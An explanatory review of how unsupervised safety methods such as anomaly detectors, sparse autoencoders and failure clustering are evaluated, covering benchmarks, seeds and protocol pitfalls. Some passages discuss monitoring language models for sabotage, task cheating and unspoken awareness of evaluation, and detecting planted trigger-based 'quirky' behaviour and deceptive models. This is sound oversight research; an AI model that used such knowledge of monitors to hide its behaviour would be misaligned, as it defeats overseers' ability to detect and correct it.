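# Evaluating unsupervised methods in neural network safety: reproducibility and shared protocols

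## The methods, their uses in safety work and why their results are hard to compare

An unsupervised method is a machine-learning method that developers fit without labels for what they want it to find. A label is an answer someone has already attached to a piece of data, such as "pedestrian" on a photograph. Unsupervised methods are useful in safety work on deep neural networks, the layered programs that interpret camera images in cars and generate the text of chatbots. These networks learn their behaviour from examples, not written rules, so engineers cannot list or label in advance every situation in which a network will go wrong.

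Anomaly detectors flag inputs that differ from a network's training data. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activations into components that a person may be able to interpret. Clustering algorithms sort a network's failures into groups that may share a cause. Researchers have published encouraging results with all three kinds of unsupervised method, but readers can seldom compare results across papers because they usually come from different tests.

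### Anomaly detectors

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, if p(x) is the probability density of an input x under normal conditions, the anomalies are the inputs for which p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small threshold. Because p is unknown in most applications, a detector computes an anomaly score that should be high where p is low, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. According to Ruff and colleagues, the field mostly works without labels because labelled anomalies often do not exist, and where a few exist, they rarely cover all the ways in which an input can be odd. Developers therefore model the normal data and treat departures from the model as suspect.

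Anomaly scores often come from an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the network learns to rely on what the training images have in common. It then tends to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the mistake, called the reconstruction error, can serve as the anomaly score.

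Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a detector of this kind, SelfOracle, for self-driving cars in a simulator. It scores each image by the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, averaged over all pixels and colour channels. They trained autoencoders on images from ordinary driving and fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive, skewed quantities, to the resulting errors. The threshold follows from the false-alarm rate that a developer is willing to accept. For a rate of 1 in 100, the threshold is the error that 99% of ordinary frames should fall below, according to the fitted curve. For one of their autoencoders, the curve had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, which gives an average error of about 0.038 and a threshold of about 0.065. While the car is driving, SelfOracle averages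 the error over the last few frames so that a single odd frame does not set off the alarm. An alarm prompts the human driver to take over, or starts the car's own recovery routine if there is no driver.

Stocco and Calzana ran 72 simulated drives. In 63 of them, they added darkness, rain, snow or fog, alone or in combination, none of which appeared in the training images. Overall, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead.

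In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) at Clausthal University of Technology tested a similar monitor in a real car, a Volkswagen ID.3 fitted with cameras and laser scanners. They drove it across a parking lot towards a person lying on the ground. The training data contained pedestrians, but none in that posture. The monitor flagged the scene, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the images. After the team retrained the perception network on the recording, the monitor no longer raised an alarm at the same scene. An alarm is also meant to switch the car from its neural networks to a simpler, rule-based reading of the laser data, but the team had not yet validated that switch. A remote operator can take control when the car cannot resolve the problem itself. The team judged the monitor qualitatively, on one staged scene, so the trial shows that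 the chain from camera to brake works, but not how often the monitor would miss a hazard or stop the car unnecessarily.

Researchers usually summarize an anomaly detector's performance over many inputs with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies that the detector catches against the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags, as the detection threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input.

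For example, suppose a detector gives two foggy camera frames the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three clear frames the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a foggy frame with a clear one. The foggy frame has the higher score in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The calculation uses no threshold, which is convenient for comparing detectors but leaves out a choice whose effects a driver would notice. With a threshold of 0.35, this detector catches both foggy frames and raises one false alarm; at 0.6, it raises no false alarm but misses one foggy frame.

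### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also rebuilds its input, but researchers apply it to the inside of another network and are less interested in the error than in the code. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, an activation vector, for every word or fragment of a word. An SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

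x ≈ b + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Here x is the activation vector, b is a fixed offset (the bias), each w is a direction, and each h is the amount of that direction in the sum. The unit that consists of a direction and the rule for switching it on is a latent. In the basic design the amounts come from h = ReLU(Ax + c), where training sets A and c, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent is therefore either off or positive. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the loss that training minimises. If x̂ stands for the rebuilt vector, it is

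loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

The first term grows when the SAE reconstructs the activation poorly. The second grows when many latents are active, or when a few are strongly active, and λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Researchers hold the directions at a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the second term by shrinking every h and lengthening every w to match, without making the code any simpler.

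An ordinary autoencoder is constrained by its narrow middle layer, whereas an SAE has a very wide middle layer and is constrained by keeping almost all of its latents at zero for any given input. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents, and they report that researchers usually work with 20 to 200 active latents per input.

Researchers name a latent later, by collecting texts on which it fires and having a person or a language model describe what those texts have in common. Latents appeal to safety researchers because they might reveal something in a model's internal state that does not appear in its output.

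Developers already use SAEs in this way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, lists SAE features among the "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in its alignment assessment, which looks for sabotage, cheating on tasks and similar conduct. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released only to selected partners, has a section analyzing the model's internals. The analyses include large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, a study of the features behind "transgressive" actions, and measurements of whether the model represents that it is being evaluated without saying so. A third-party summary of the section, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, with latents given names such as "strategic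 manipulation" and "security bypass".

These reports combine SAE evidence with many behavioural tests, so one faulty latent would not overturn an assessment. But if a latent named "strategic manipulation" also fires on, say, accounts of chess openings, an investigator who trusts the name will misread what the model is doing. How well the names fit has to be evaluated separately, because the training loss does not measure this. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent at a time and still explain nothing about the model.

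### Clusters of failures

IEE, a supplier of sensors to the car industry, has been developing a system that tells from a camera image where a driver is looking. Its networks sort gaze into eight directions and sometimes get the direction wrong. The simulator that generates many of the eye images turns the virtual head between 160 and 220 degrees, with all angles equally likely, so very few images show a head near either end of the range, where one eye is barely visible. A network may fail on most of those images and still have a good average accuracy.

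*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduces HUDD, a method for finding such cases. For each test image the network got wrong, HUDD computes a heatmap of an inner layer, which is a table of how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer. It does this by working backwards from the output, dividing the output's score among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions. It then measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and groups the images whose heatmaps are close together, on the assumption that errors with similar patterns of neuron contributions probably have the same cause.

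Engineers identify the cause themselves. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes how an engineer looks at a few images from each cluster to find what they share, which for the gaze network might be a closed eye. The engineer then assesses how likely that situation is on the road, how dangerous the failure would be and what countermeasure would help, as the car industry's functional safety standards require.

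Several methods can do the grouping. The k-means algorithm needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Hierarchical clustering starts with every item in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters, which produces a tree that an analyst can cut at any level. Density-based clustering forms groups where items lie close together and can leave out isolated items as noise.

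Fahmy and colleagues chose hierarchical clustering, largely because nobody knows beforehand how many causes of failure there are. They chose the number of clusters, between 11 and 20, from the bend in a curve of within-cluster variation. They also argued against k-means on the basis of worst-case running times, but left an experimental comparison to later work. SAFE, a related method from *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), uses density-based clustering. In a test on head poses, one of its clusters consisted of images with a hidden eye, which the study calls a plausible reason for the failures, though SAFE has no mechanism for confirming a cause.

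Clusters can also help monitor a system while it operates. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) gave a vision-language model, which takes images and text, a list of failure clusters as context and asked it to spot danger in driving videos. The clusters improved its score on 200 familiar videos and helped it maintain its performance on 200 videos from a separate crash data set. In a navigation task, recognising a known kind of failure triggered a simpler path planner in time to prevent a collision.

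### The known answer

None of these methods uses labels for fitting, but testing them requires a known answer to compare the results with. This is the central difficulty in evaluating them, and researchers work around it in different ways.

If SelfOracle raises an alarm while a car keeps to its lane in simulated rain, Stocco and Calzana count the alarm as false, because their known answer is whether the car crashes or leaves the road shortly afterwards. A researcher whose known answer is whether the weather differs from the training data would count the same alarm as a success. The difference is visible in Stocco and Calzana's results. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, one of their detectors gave 4.2% in ordinary conditions and 13.4% in the drives with altered weather or light.

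The word "anomaly" can also be defined in different ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) starts from the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which a developer has to argue that a system is safe. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside that domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to have learned it. The car should not rely on its network's output in either case, but a test set made only of foreign signs will not lower the score of a detector that misses the rare European ones.

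Other researchers take their correct answers from existing data sets. The image classifier benchmarks in *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treat one whole data set as in-distribution, meaning of the kind the network was trained for, and images from other data sets as out-of-distribution. These labels are clear and easy to obtain, but telling photographs from handwritten digits is quite different from noticing a person lying on the road. For failure clusters, an engineer often judges the correct answer from a few images. SAEs have no correct answers to check against, because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers fall back on proxies such as reconstruction quality and sparsity.

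### Reproducible and replicable results

A result is reproducible if running the same code on the same data produces it again. It is replicable if a new run with different seeds, data or code supports the same conclusion. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in a computation, such as a network's starting weights or the order of its training images.

A result can easily be reproducible without being replicable. Suppose a group trains an autoencoder with seed 7, reports an AUROC of 0.83 and concludes that it beats an older detector, which scores 0.80 on the same data. The group publishes everything, and anyone who runs the code gets exactly the same score. A second group then trains the same autoencoder with ten other seeds and gets scores between 0.74 and 0.84, with an average of 0.79. The original score is reproducible, but the conclusion that the new detector is better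 does not replicate, because it depended on a lucky seed.

Karvonen and colleagues require all metrics in SAEBench to be deterministic, so that the same SAE always gets the same score. This makes the scoring reproducible, but it does not show whether a second SAE, trained from another seed, would score as well or contain the same latents.

### The choices behind a score

An evaluation protocol is the full set of choices an evaluator makes to get from a method to its published score. In rough order, the evaluator chooses the data, tuning, metric, baselines, repeats and scale.

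Changing the test data can change a detector's score even if the detector stays the same. In the example with five frames, replacing the clear frame that scored 0.5 with an easier one that scores 0.2 raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 1. Yang and colleagues complain that some authors report results only on data sets where their method does well, and that image preprocessing differs even between papers that use the same benchmark. They also point out that scores on some benchmarks already exceed 99%, so further gains there mean little.

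Tuning covers every setting that a person has to choose, from the size of an autoencoder to the number of clusters. When Stocco and Calzana lowered the accepted false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the share of misbehaviours caught by one of their detectors fell from 76% to 55%. They set both thresholds using only data from ordinary driving. If they had tried many thresholds and kept the one that did best on the labelled crashes, a practice known as oracle selection, they would have reported a figure that nobody could rely on for a car in use, because a threshold can't be chosen using crashes that haven't happened yet.

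The choice of metric matters just as much. That same detector has an AUROC of 0.902 but an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.354. The second score is lower because it depends on how many alarms are correct, and crashes are rare. At the looser threshold, only 149 of the detector's 453 alarms came before a crash.

Scores are also judged against baselines, which are less reliable than they look. Stocco and Calzana compared SelfOracle with DeepRoad, an earlier method with no released code. They rebuilt DeepRoad from its published description and trained it on 3,000 images, where the original had used 600. The extra images should have helped DeepRoad, but the comparison is still with their version of it, and any mistake in the rebuilding would favour SelfOracle.

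Repeats show how far a score moves from one seed to the next, and a single run cannot show this.

Scale multiplies the computation needed for everything discussed so far. HUDD compares every failing image with every other, so the largest set that Fahmy and colleagues clustered, 5,371 images, required about 14.4 million comparisons, and twice as many images would require about four times as many. Scale can also change how methods rank. Karvonen and colleagues found that the differences between SAE designs showed more clearly in large dictionaries than in small ones, so an evaluator who tests only small SAEs may rate two designs as equal when a larger test would show that one is better.

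## Building test data with known answers

The first choice in an evaluation protocol is the data, which determines where the known answers come from. Evaluators can treat everything in a second data set as abnormal, or leave some classes out of training and include them in the test. They can also deliberately introduce a fault, or generate data from a formula they wrote.

Evaluators who borrow images or withhold classes assume that the data a network receives in use will differ from its training data in much the same way as the test data do. Those who plant a fault assume that a natural fault would leave similar traces, and those who generate data assume that their formula resembles the process that produces real data.

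### Borrowed data sets

In four of OpenOOD's nine benchmarks, Yang and colleagues test whether a detector can separate an image classifier's own test images from outsiders taken from other data sets. In four others the outsiders come from withheld classes, and in one they are photographs of defective industrial products. The classifier learns from class labels, but most of the detectors are unsupervised in the sense that they never see a labelled outsider.

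*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark and named three pitfalls that had made progress in the field hard to follow. Researchers work on the same problem under two names, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and open-set recognition, and compare methods only within their own branch. They also test on different data sets, and a survey of more than 100 recent conference papers found no consistent pattern in their choices. Some train or tune their detectors on the same OOD images they later test on, which inflates their scores.

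Their benchmark for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as birds and trucks, shows how they deal with these problems. They divide the outsiders into a near group and a far group. The near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show everyday objects from other classes. The far group contains handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures, and the landscapes and interiors of Places365.

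Some images in the borrowed datasets show things that belong to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. Yang and colleagues had removed 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet, so two versions of the same benchmark differ slightly. The 1,203 images are 12% of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images. If they had stayed in, a flawless detector would have scored them like ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It would have ranked the other 88% correctly against CIFAR-10 images every time, but these 12% only about half the time, so its AUROC would have been 0.94 instead of 1.

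Borrowed images can also be too easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues left out two popular sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because resizing had left visible traces that a detector can pick up without using the content of the images. They also dropped ImageNet-O, which Yang and colleagues had still used. Its creators had picked images that fool one particular network with one detector, so the set is biased against that detector and similar ones.

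For CIFAR-10, the near and far groups depend on what the images show. ImageNet-1K is much larger, and its 1,000 classes cover so much that Zhang and colleagues could not say which outside classes are close to it. They instead put a data set in the near group if existing detectors did badly on it. This gives a useful scale of difficulty, but the scale depends on which detectors existed at the time. Groups based on content do not always match difficulty. On CIFAR-100, the simplest detector in the comparison had an AUROC of 0.803 on the near group (everyday objects) and 0.778 on the far group (digits and textures), so the near group was slightly easier to detect.

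To prevent leaks, Zhang and colleagues set aside 20 Tiny ImageNet classes (1,000 images) for tuning and kept them out of the test. Methods that train on examples of outsiders must also take those examples from classes that do not overlap with the test classes. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, which left 597.

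The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule. Yang and colleagues gave three methods the whole training set of Tiny ImageNet as examples of outsiders and then tested them on Tiny ImageNet, so the detectors could learn in advance what to find. Even so, one of the three, outlier exposure, had a near AUROC of only 0.764 on CIFAR-10, well below the 0.869 of the simplest detector, and Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary. They suspected that the score was low partly because some of the extra images showed CIFAR-10 classes, which taught the method to treat normal pictures as abnormal. In version 1.5, which used the 597 separate classes, outlier exposure reached 0.948, the highest near score in the main CIFAR-10 results. The conclusion about methods that use extra data thus changed after the data was corrected, though the two versions also differ in other ways.

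Even under the corrected rule, the training and test outsiders are related, because both the 597 classes and Tiny ImageNet come from ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found that training on outsiders helps mainly when the test outsiders resemble those used in training. A developer who cannot guess what a system will encounter should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

Zhang and colleagues also added a harder test, full-spectrum detection, in which some of the normal images look unusual. These images come from three variants of ImageNet. One has 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, one shows familiar objects in other styles, and one has newly collected photographs of the original classes. Flagging a blurred photograph of a dog counts as a false alarm because it still shows a dog. For most detectors, the near AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 0.10 when these images were added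 to the normal set. The simplest detector fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662, was for MOS, which groups the classes into broader families.

It is debatable whether those alarms are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person labelling photographs would never call a blurred dog unknown, and that a classifier that refuses to answer on such images loses the ability to handle them. They criticise another library, PyTorch-OOD, for rewarding detectors that flag these images. Yet the classifier's accuracy was only 54% on the full-spectrum normal images, compared with 76% on the ordinary ones. Many of the alarms may have been for images that the classifier got wrong, and a driver would want a warning in those cases. Stocco and Calzana avoided the question in their driving tests by using crashes to decide whether an alarm was correct, which is possible only where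 a simulator can show what happens next.

Version 1.5 covers 40 methods, and none is best in every setting. The table gives the AUROC of four, chosen to show how the ranking changes. MSP, the simple detector mentioned above, flags an image if the classifier has little confidence in its top answer. KNN measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest training images. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing a score, and RotPred trains the network to recognise rotated pictures as an extra task. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

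| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.816 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| RotPred | 0.927 | 0.816 | 0.765 | 0.900 |

A researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 would choose RotPred and reject ASH, but ASH is the best of the four in both groups on ImageNet-1K. ASH did much worse, however, when Zhang and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. Training with altered copies of the images often helped across methods, and ASH combined with one such technique had the best near score on ImageNet-1K, 0.822. Methods that change how the classifier trains did well on the small data sets, while methods that only process the outputs or activations of a finished classifier did better on the large ones. Some of the complicated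 detectors took orders of magnitude longer per image than the simple ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times, except on ImageNet-1K. Yang and colleagues had used single runs throughout. Repeated runs show how much chance in training affects the results, but because every run is tested on the same out-of-distribution examples, they do not show whether the methods would rank in the same order with a different selection.

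### Held-out classes

An evaluator can vary the selection by splitting a single data set. With ten kinds of handwritten digit, for example, a network might be trained on six and tested on all ten. The known and unknown images then come from the same source, so a detector cannot succeed by picking up differences in camera or image size. However, the task is smaller, because the network never learns the full data set. The result also depends on which classes the evaluator withholds. There are 210 ways to choose six digits from ten, and about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 600 classes from ImageNet's 1,000, but researchers usually average over no more than five splits.

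Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much this matters. They first trained a network 100 times, with different seeds, on each of five splits of the digits. The AUROC of the MSP detector differed between splits and also varied considerably within a single split. They then ran each of five detectors 1,000 times on each of several colour image data sets, with new random classes each time. This took about 113 hours on two high-end graphics processors.

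They used the 1,000 runs to simulate the usual kind of study. They drew five runs per detector at random, averaged them, recorded which detector scored best, and repeated this 10,000 times. Three of the five detectors each had a substantial chance of winning on every data set and every metric. If five runs were enough, the same detector would nearly always have won. On Tiny ImageNet with one version of the precision-recall score, every detector, including the basic one, won more than 15% of the time. A researcher who proposes any of those three detectors could run an honest five-split comparison and have a good chance of finding the new method best.

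Kirchheim and colleagues propose treating the score as a random quantity and estimating its average. If s(r) is the score a method gets with random seed r, where the seed determines the class split as well as the training, the estimate after N runs is

average score ≈ (s(r₁) + s(r₂) + … + s(r_N)) / N

The usual protocol is to run each detector five times and compare the average scores. The proposal is to keep adding runs until a statistical test can distinguish the methods. Suppose each detector's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs. With five independent runs per detector, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.03 × √(2/5), or about 0.019, which is too large to reliably detect a true advantage of 0.01. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 72 runs of each detector. In the actual experiment, five or fewer runs were enough for only six pairs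 of detectors, and for some pairs even 1,000 runs did not reveal a significant difference.

An evaluator who checks for significance after every run and stops at the first significant result will declare a difference too often, so fixing the number of runs beforehand is safer. If it takes 1,000 runs to tell two detectors apart, the difference is probably too small to matter in practice.

Repeating the test over many runs also does not make withheld classes a worst case. Kirchheim and colleagues trained networks on part of CIFAR-100 and compared the withheld classes with other kinds of outsider. The MSP detector recognised house numbers more easily than the withheld classes, as expected, but it often did worse on images of pure random noise. A detector can therefore score lower than it does on withheld classes, even on inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

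### Faulty labels in time series

Image benchmarks take their labels from classes, which people can usually agree on. In a time series, a sequence of measurements such as a machine's sensor readings, someone has to decide when an anomaly begins and ends. Park and Kang (2026), in *PaAno*, list two faults that earlier studies found in widely used test sets. Some stretches labelled as anomalies look just like the normal data, and some sets contain only one anomaly per series, or always have it at the end.

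Both faults distort the scores. If nothing in the measurements separates a labelled anomaly from normal behaviour, a detector can find it only by luck, and one that seems to find it may have fitted noise. An anomaly that always comes at the end makes success too easy. If the last 50 of 1,000 measurements are abnormal, a detector that ignores their values and uses each measurement's position in the series, from 1 to 1,000, as its anomaly score has a perfect AUROC of 1.

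Liu and Paparrizos published the TSB-AD benchmark in 2024 to fix such problems. According to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), they removed series with labelling errors, biases or too little context to recognise an anomaly. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 1,070 series from 40 data sets, with fixed lists of which files to use for tuning and which for the final score. The standard evaluation uses 350 series with one measured quantity and 180 with several. *PaAno+* (2026) reports that 4.5% of time points are abnormal in the first group and 5.0% in the second.

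The anomalies in the cleaned collection still differ greatly from one data set to another. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) gives details for eight of the data sets. One has two series, each with more than 800 anomalies, most of them a single measurement long. Another has one series with four anomalies that last 750 measurements on average, so a detector's result there depends on four events. Averages over such a mixture favour the most common kind of anomaly, so evaluators who want to know what a detector misses have to look at the data sets separately.

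Researchers also use TSB-AD in different ways, so results from two papers that use it may not be comparable. *Tiny but Trusted* reports on the eight data sets, which contain 64 series, while Park and Kang use TSB-AD's tests for single and multiple measured quantities. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* scores the detectors on each full series, including the part they trained on. That part should contain only normal data that the detector has already seen, and adding many easy normal points can raise an AUROC.

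The labels don't identify which sensors are abnormal, which matters to an engineer. According to *No Scale Left Behind*, each moment in the files has a single label, normal or abnormal, even when a series records hundreds of sensors. A detector therefore gets full credit for raising an alarm at the right moment, even if it responded to the wrong sensor. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), a newer benchmark, lists TSB-AD among the earlier collections without labels for individual sensors.

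### Behaviour trained in on purpose

Some detectors look for anomalies inside a network instead of in its input. A language model might answer an ordinary-looking question through an unusual internal process, for example by repeating a common misconception when it could have worked out the correct answer. In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers record the model's activations on trusted examples and flag later inputs that produce different-looking activations. They do not need to understand the activations or know in advance what might go wrong.

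No existing data set records when a model has reasoned in an unusual way, so researchers train models to behave unusually and record when the behaviour should appear. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did this at EleutherAI in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using data sets that Mallen and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. Each prompt contains a name and a question about arithmetic, capital cities, city populations or a similar subject. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it was Bob.

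The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions, and the test mixes Alice's and Bob's hard ones. The split imitates a problem in supervising capable models, where people can check answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. A good detector should flag Bob's hard questions and accept Alice's as normal, even though both are new to it.

In the original data, every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob". A detector could therefore succeed by checking for the name Alice, without picking up anything about how the model reached its answer. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They trained the detector on examples with four of the Alice-like names and tested it on twelve other names of each kind. With one of the standard detectors on Mistral, scores then fell or stayed the same on every subject but one, and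 many fell a lot, so part of the earlier success had come from the names.

Johnston and colleagues ran into two more problems that can affect any test with a planted fault. First, in a set of science questions, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false". Alice's hard questions therefore differed from the training examples in a way unrelated to Bob, and a detector could respond to that difference instead. They kept this set to test how well the detectors worked under the shift. Second, some models never learned the faulty behaviour. Llama did not learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the science questions or on a set about which hemisphere a city lies in. They excluded those cases because there was nothing to detect, so a low score would not have shown a weakness in the detector.

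On the remaining combinations, the results depended strongly on the model and the subject. The best reported detector averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It was fitted using the unlabelled test prompts, which is suitable for reviewing old records but not for catching the first bad answer as it happens. Outside arithmetic, all the average scores on Llama were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same subjects, whichever part of the activations they used. The test therefore largely measures how far apart training happened to push the two behaviours in each model.

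Bob's rule of thumb sometimes gives the right answer, and Johnston and colleagues scored those questions separately. With Mistral, the best detector did almost as well on them as on the others (0.926 against 0.964), and with Llama it did slightly better (0.806 against 0.766). It detects that the model is in its Bob mode whether or not the answer is wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims for this, but someone who wants to catch wrong answers would get many alarms on correct ones.

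The larger doubt is that a behaviour planted by fine-tuning on thousands of prompts with a simple trigger may leave a clearer mark in the activations than one a model picks up by accident. Johnston and colleagues call their tasks and triggers relatively simple and their experiments exploratory. They also tried a detector modelled on one that had worked well on models other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and it did substantially worse on the quirky models. A high score on one planted behaviour is weak evidence about another, and weaker still about a model whose training favoured hiding what it does. The same doubt applies when evaluators of clustering methods plant a cause of failure and check whether the clusters recover it.

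### Generated activations

A planted behaviour gives only part of the answer for an SAE, which is supposed to find thousands of components at once. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates synthetic activation vectors without using a language model. It follows the usual assumption in SAE research about real models, that each concept corresponds to a direction and an activation is a sum of the directions of the active concepts.

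Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard data set, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. They use cosine similarity to measure how closely these directions align. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For each direction, they take the largest similarity to any other direction, ignoring the sign. These values average about 0.15.

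To produce one activation vector, the generator first selects which directions fire. It draws a random number for each direction from a standard normal distribution and switches the direction on if the number exceeds a threshold set by how often that direction should fire. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some directions tend to fire together. The base rates run from 40% for the most common direction to 0.05% for the rarest, since a few concepts appear often in real text and most are rare.

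Next, the generator applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the directions, arranged in 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, with four children per parent (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 directions). A child can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one of four siblings can be active at a time. Finally, the generator gives each active direction a random strength, sums the scaled directions and adds a fixed offset. Each vector has 34 active directions on average.

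The SAE sees only the finished vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training it with 4,096 latents, far fewer than there are directions, because real SAEs are probably also smaller than the number of concepts in a language model. The evaluator then has to decide which latent corresponds to which true direction. Consider an example with three true directions, d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1), and an SAE whose latents have learned w₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and w₃ = (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarities are:

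| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| w₂ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| w₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Matching each latent to its most similar direction pairs w₁ with d₁ and both w₂ and w₃ with d₃. The average similarity is (0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or 0.87, which is high even though no latent is matched to d₂. One-to-one matching prevents this double counting. Of the six possible one-to-one pairings, the best is w₁ with d₂, w₂ with d₁ and w₃ with d₃, which gives (0.6 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or 0.73. Choosing the closest pairs first would miss this pairing. It would match w₃ with d₃ and w₁ with d₁, leaving w₂ with d₂ at a similarity of 0 and lowering the average to 0.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility, which would be infeasible with 4,096 latents.

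Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this average the mean correlation coefficient. In the example, the best overall pairing assigns w₁ to d₂, although w₁ is closer to d₁, so an investigator cannot infer what a latent stands for from a single pair. The calculation ignores signs, so a latent that points exactly opposite to a true direction counts as a perfect match. Chance scores are above 0, because the space is so crowded that even a random direction will probably have a similarity of about 0.15 or more with some true direction.

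They therefore also report other measures. Uniqueness is the number of different true directions among the latents' best matches, divided by the number of latents, which is 2/3 in the example. Another measure checks whether each latent fires when, and only when, its best-matching direction is active. If the direction is active in 100 vectors and the latent fires in 80, of which 60 are correct, its precision is 60/80 and its recall is 60/100. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67.

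Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the true directions in their data and found that SAEs that reconstruct the activations well often have not learned them. Of the five designs they trained, Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller portions of the dictionary are also trained to reconstruct the vectors on their own, had the best matching and F1 scores but reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, taking whichever best fits what is left of the vector. They improved reconstruction by using the overlap between crowded directions, without learning the true ones. No design recovered the directions perfectly.

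Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE design that fails when activations really are sums of directions is unlikely to work on a real model, where they may not be. This argument holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other respects. They estimate that its crowding corresponds to about a billion concepts in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. If the model has far fewer, a design could fail the synthetic test because of the crowding and still work on the model. Reassuringly, several patterns known from real models also appear in the synthetic data, including that Matryoshka SAEs do well in SAEBench despite their poor reconstruction.

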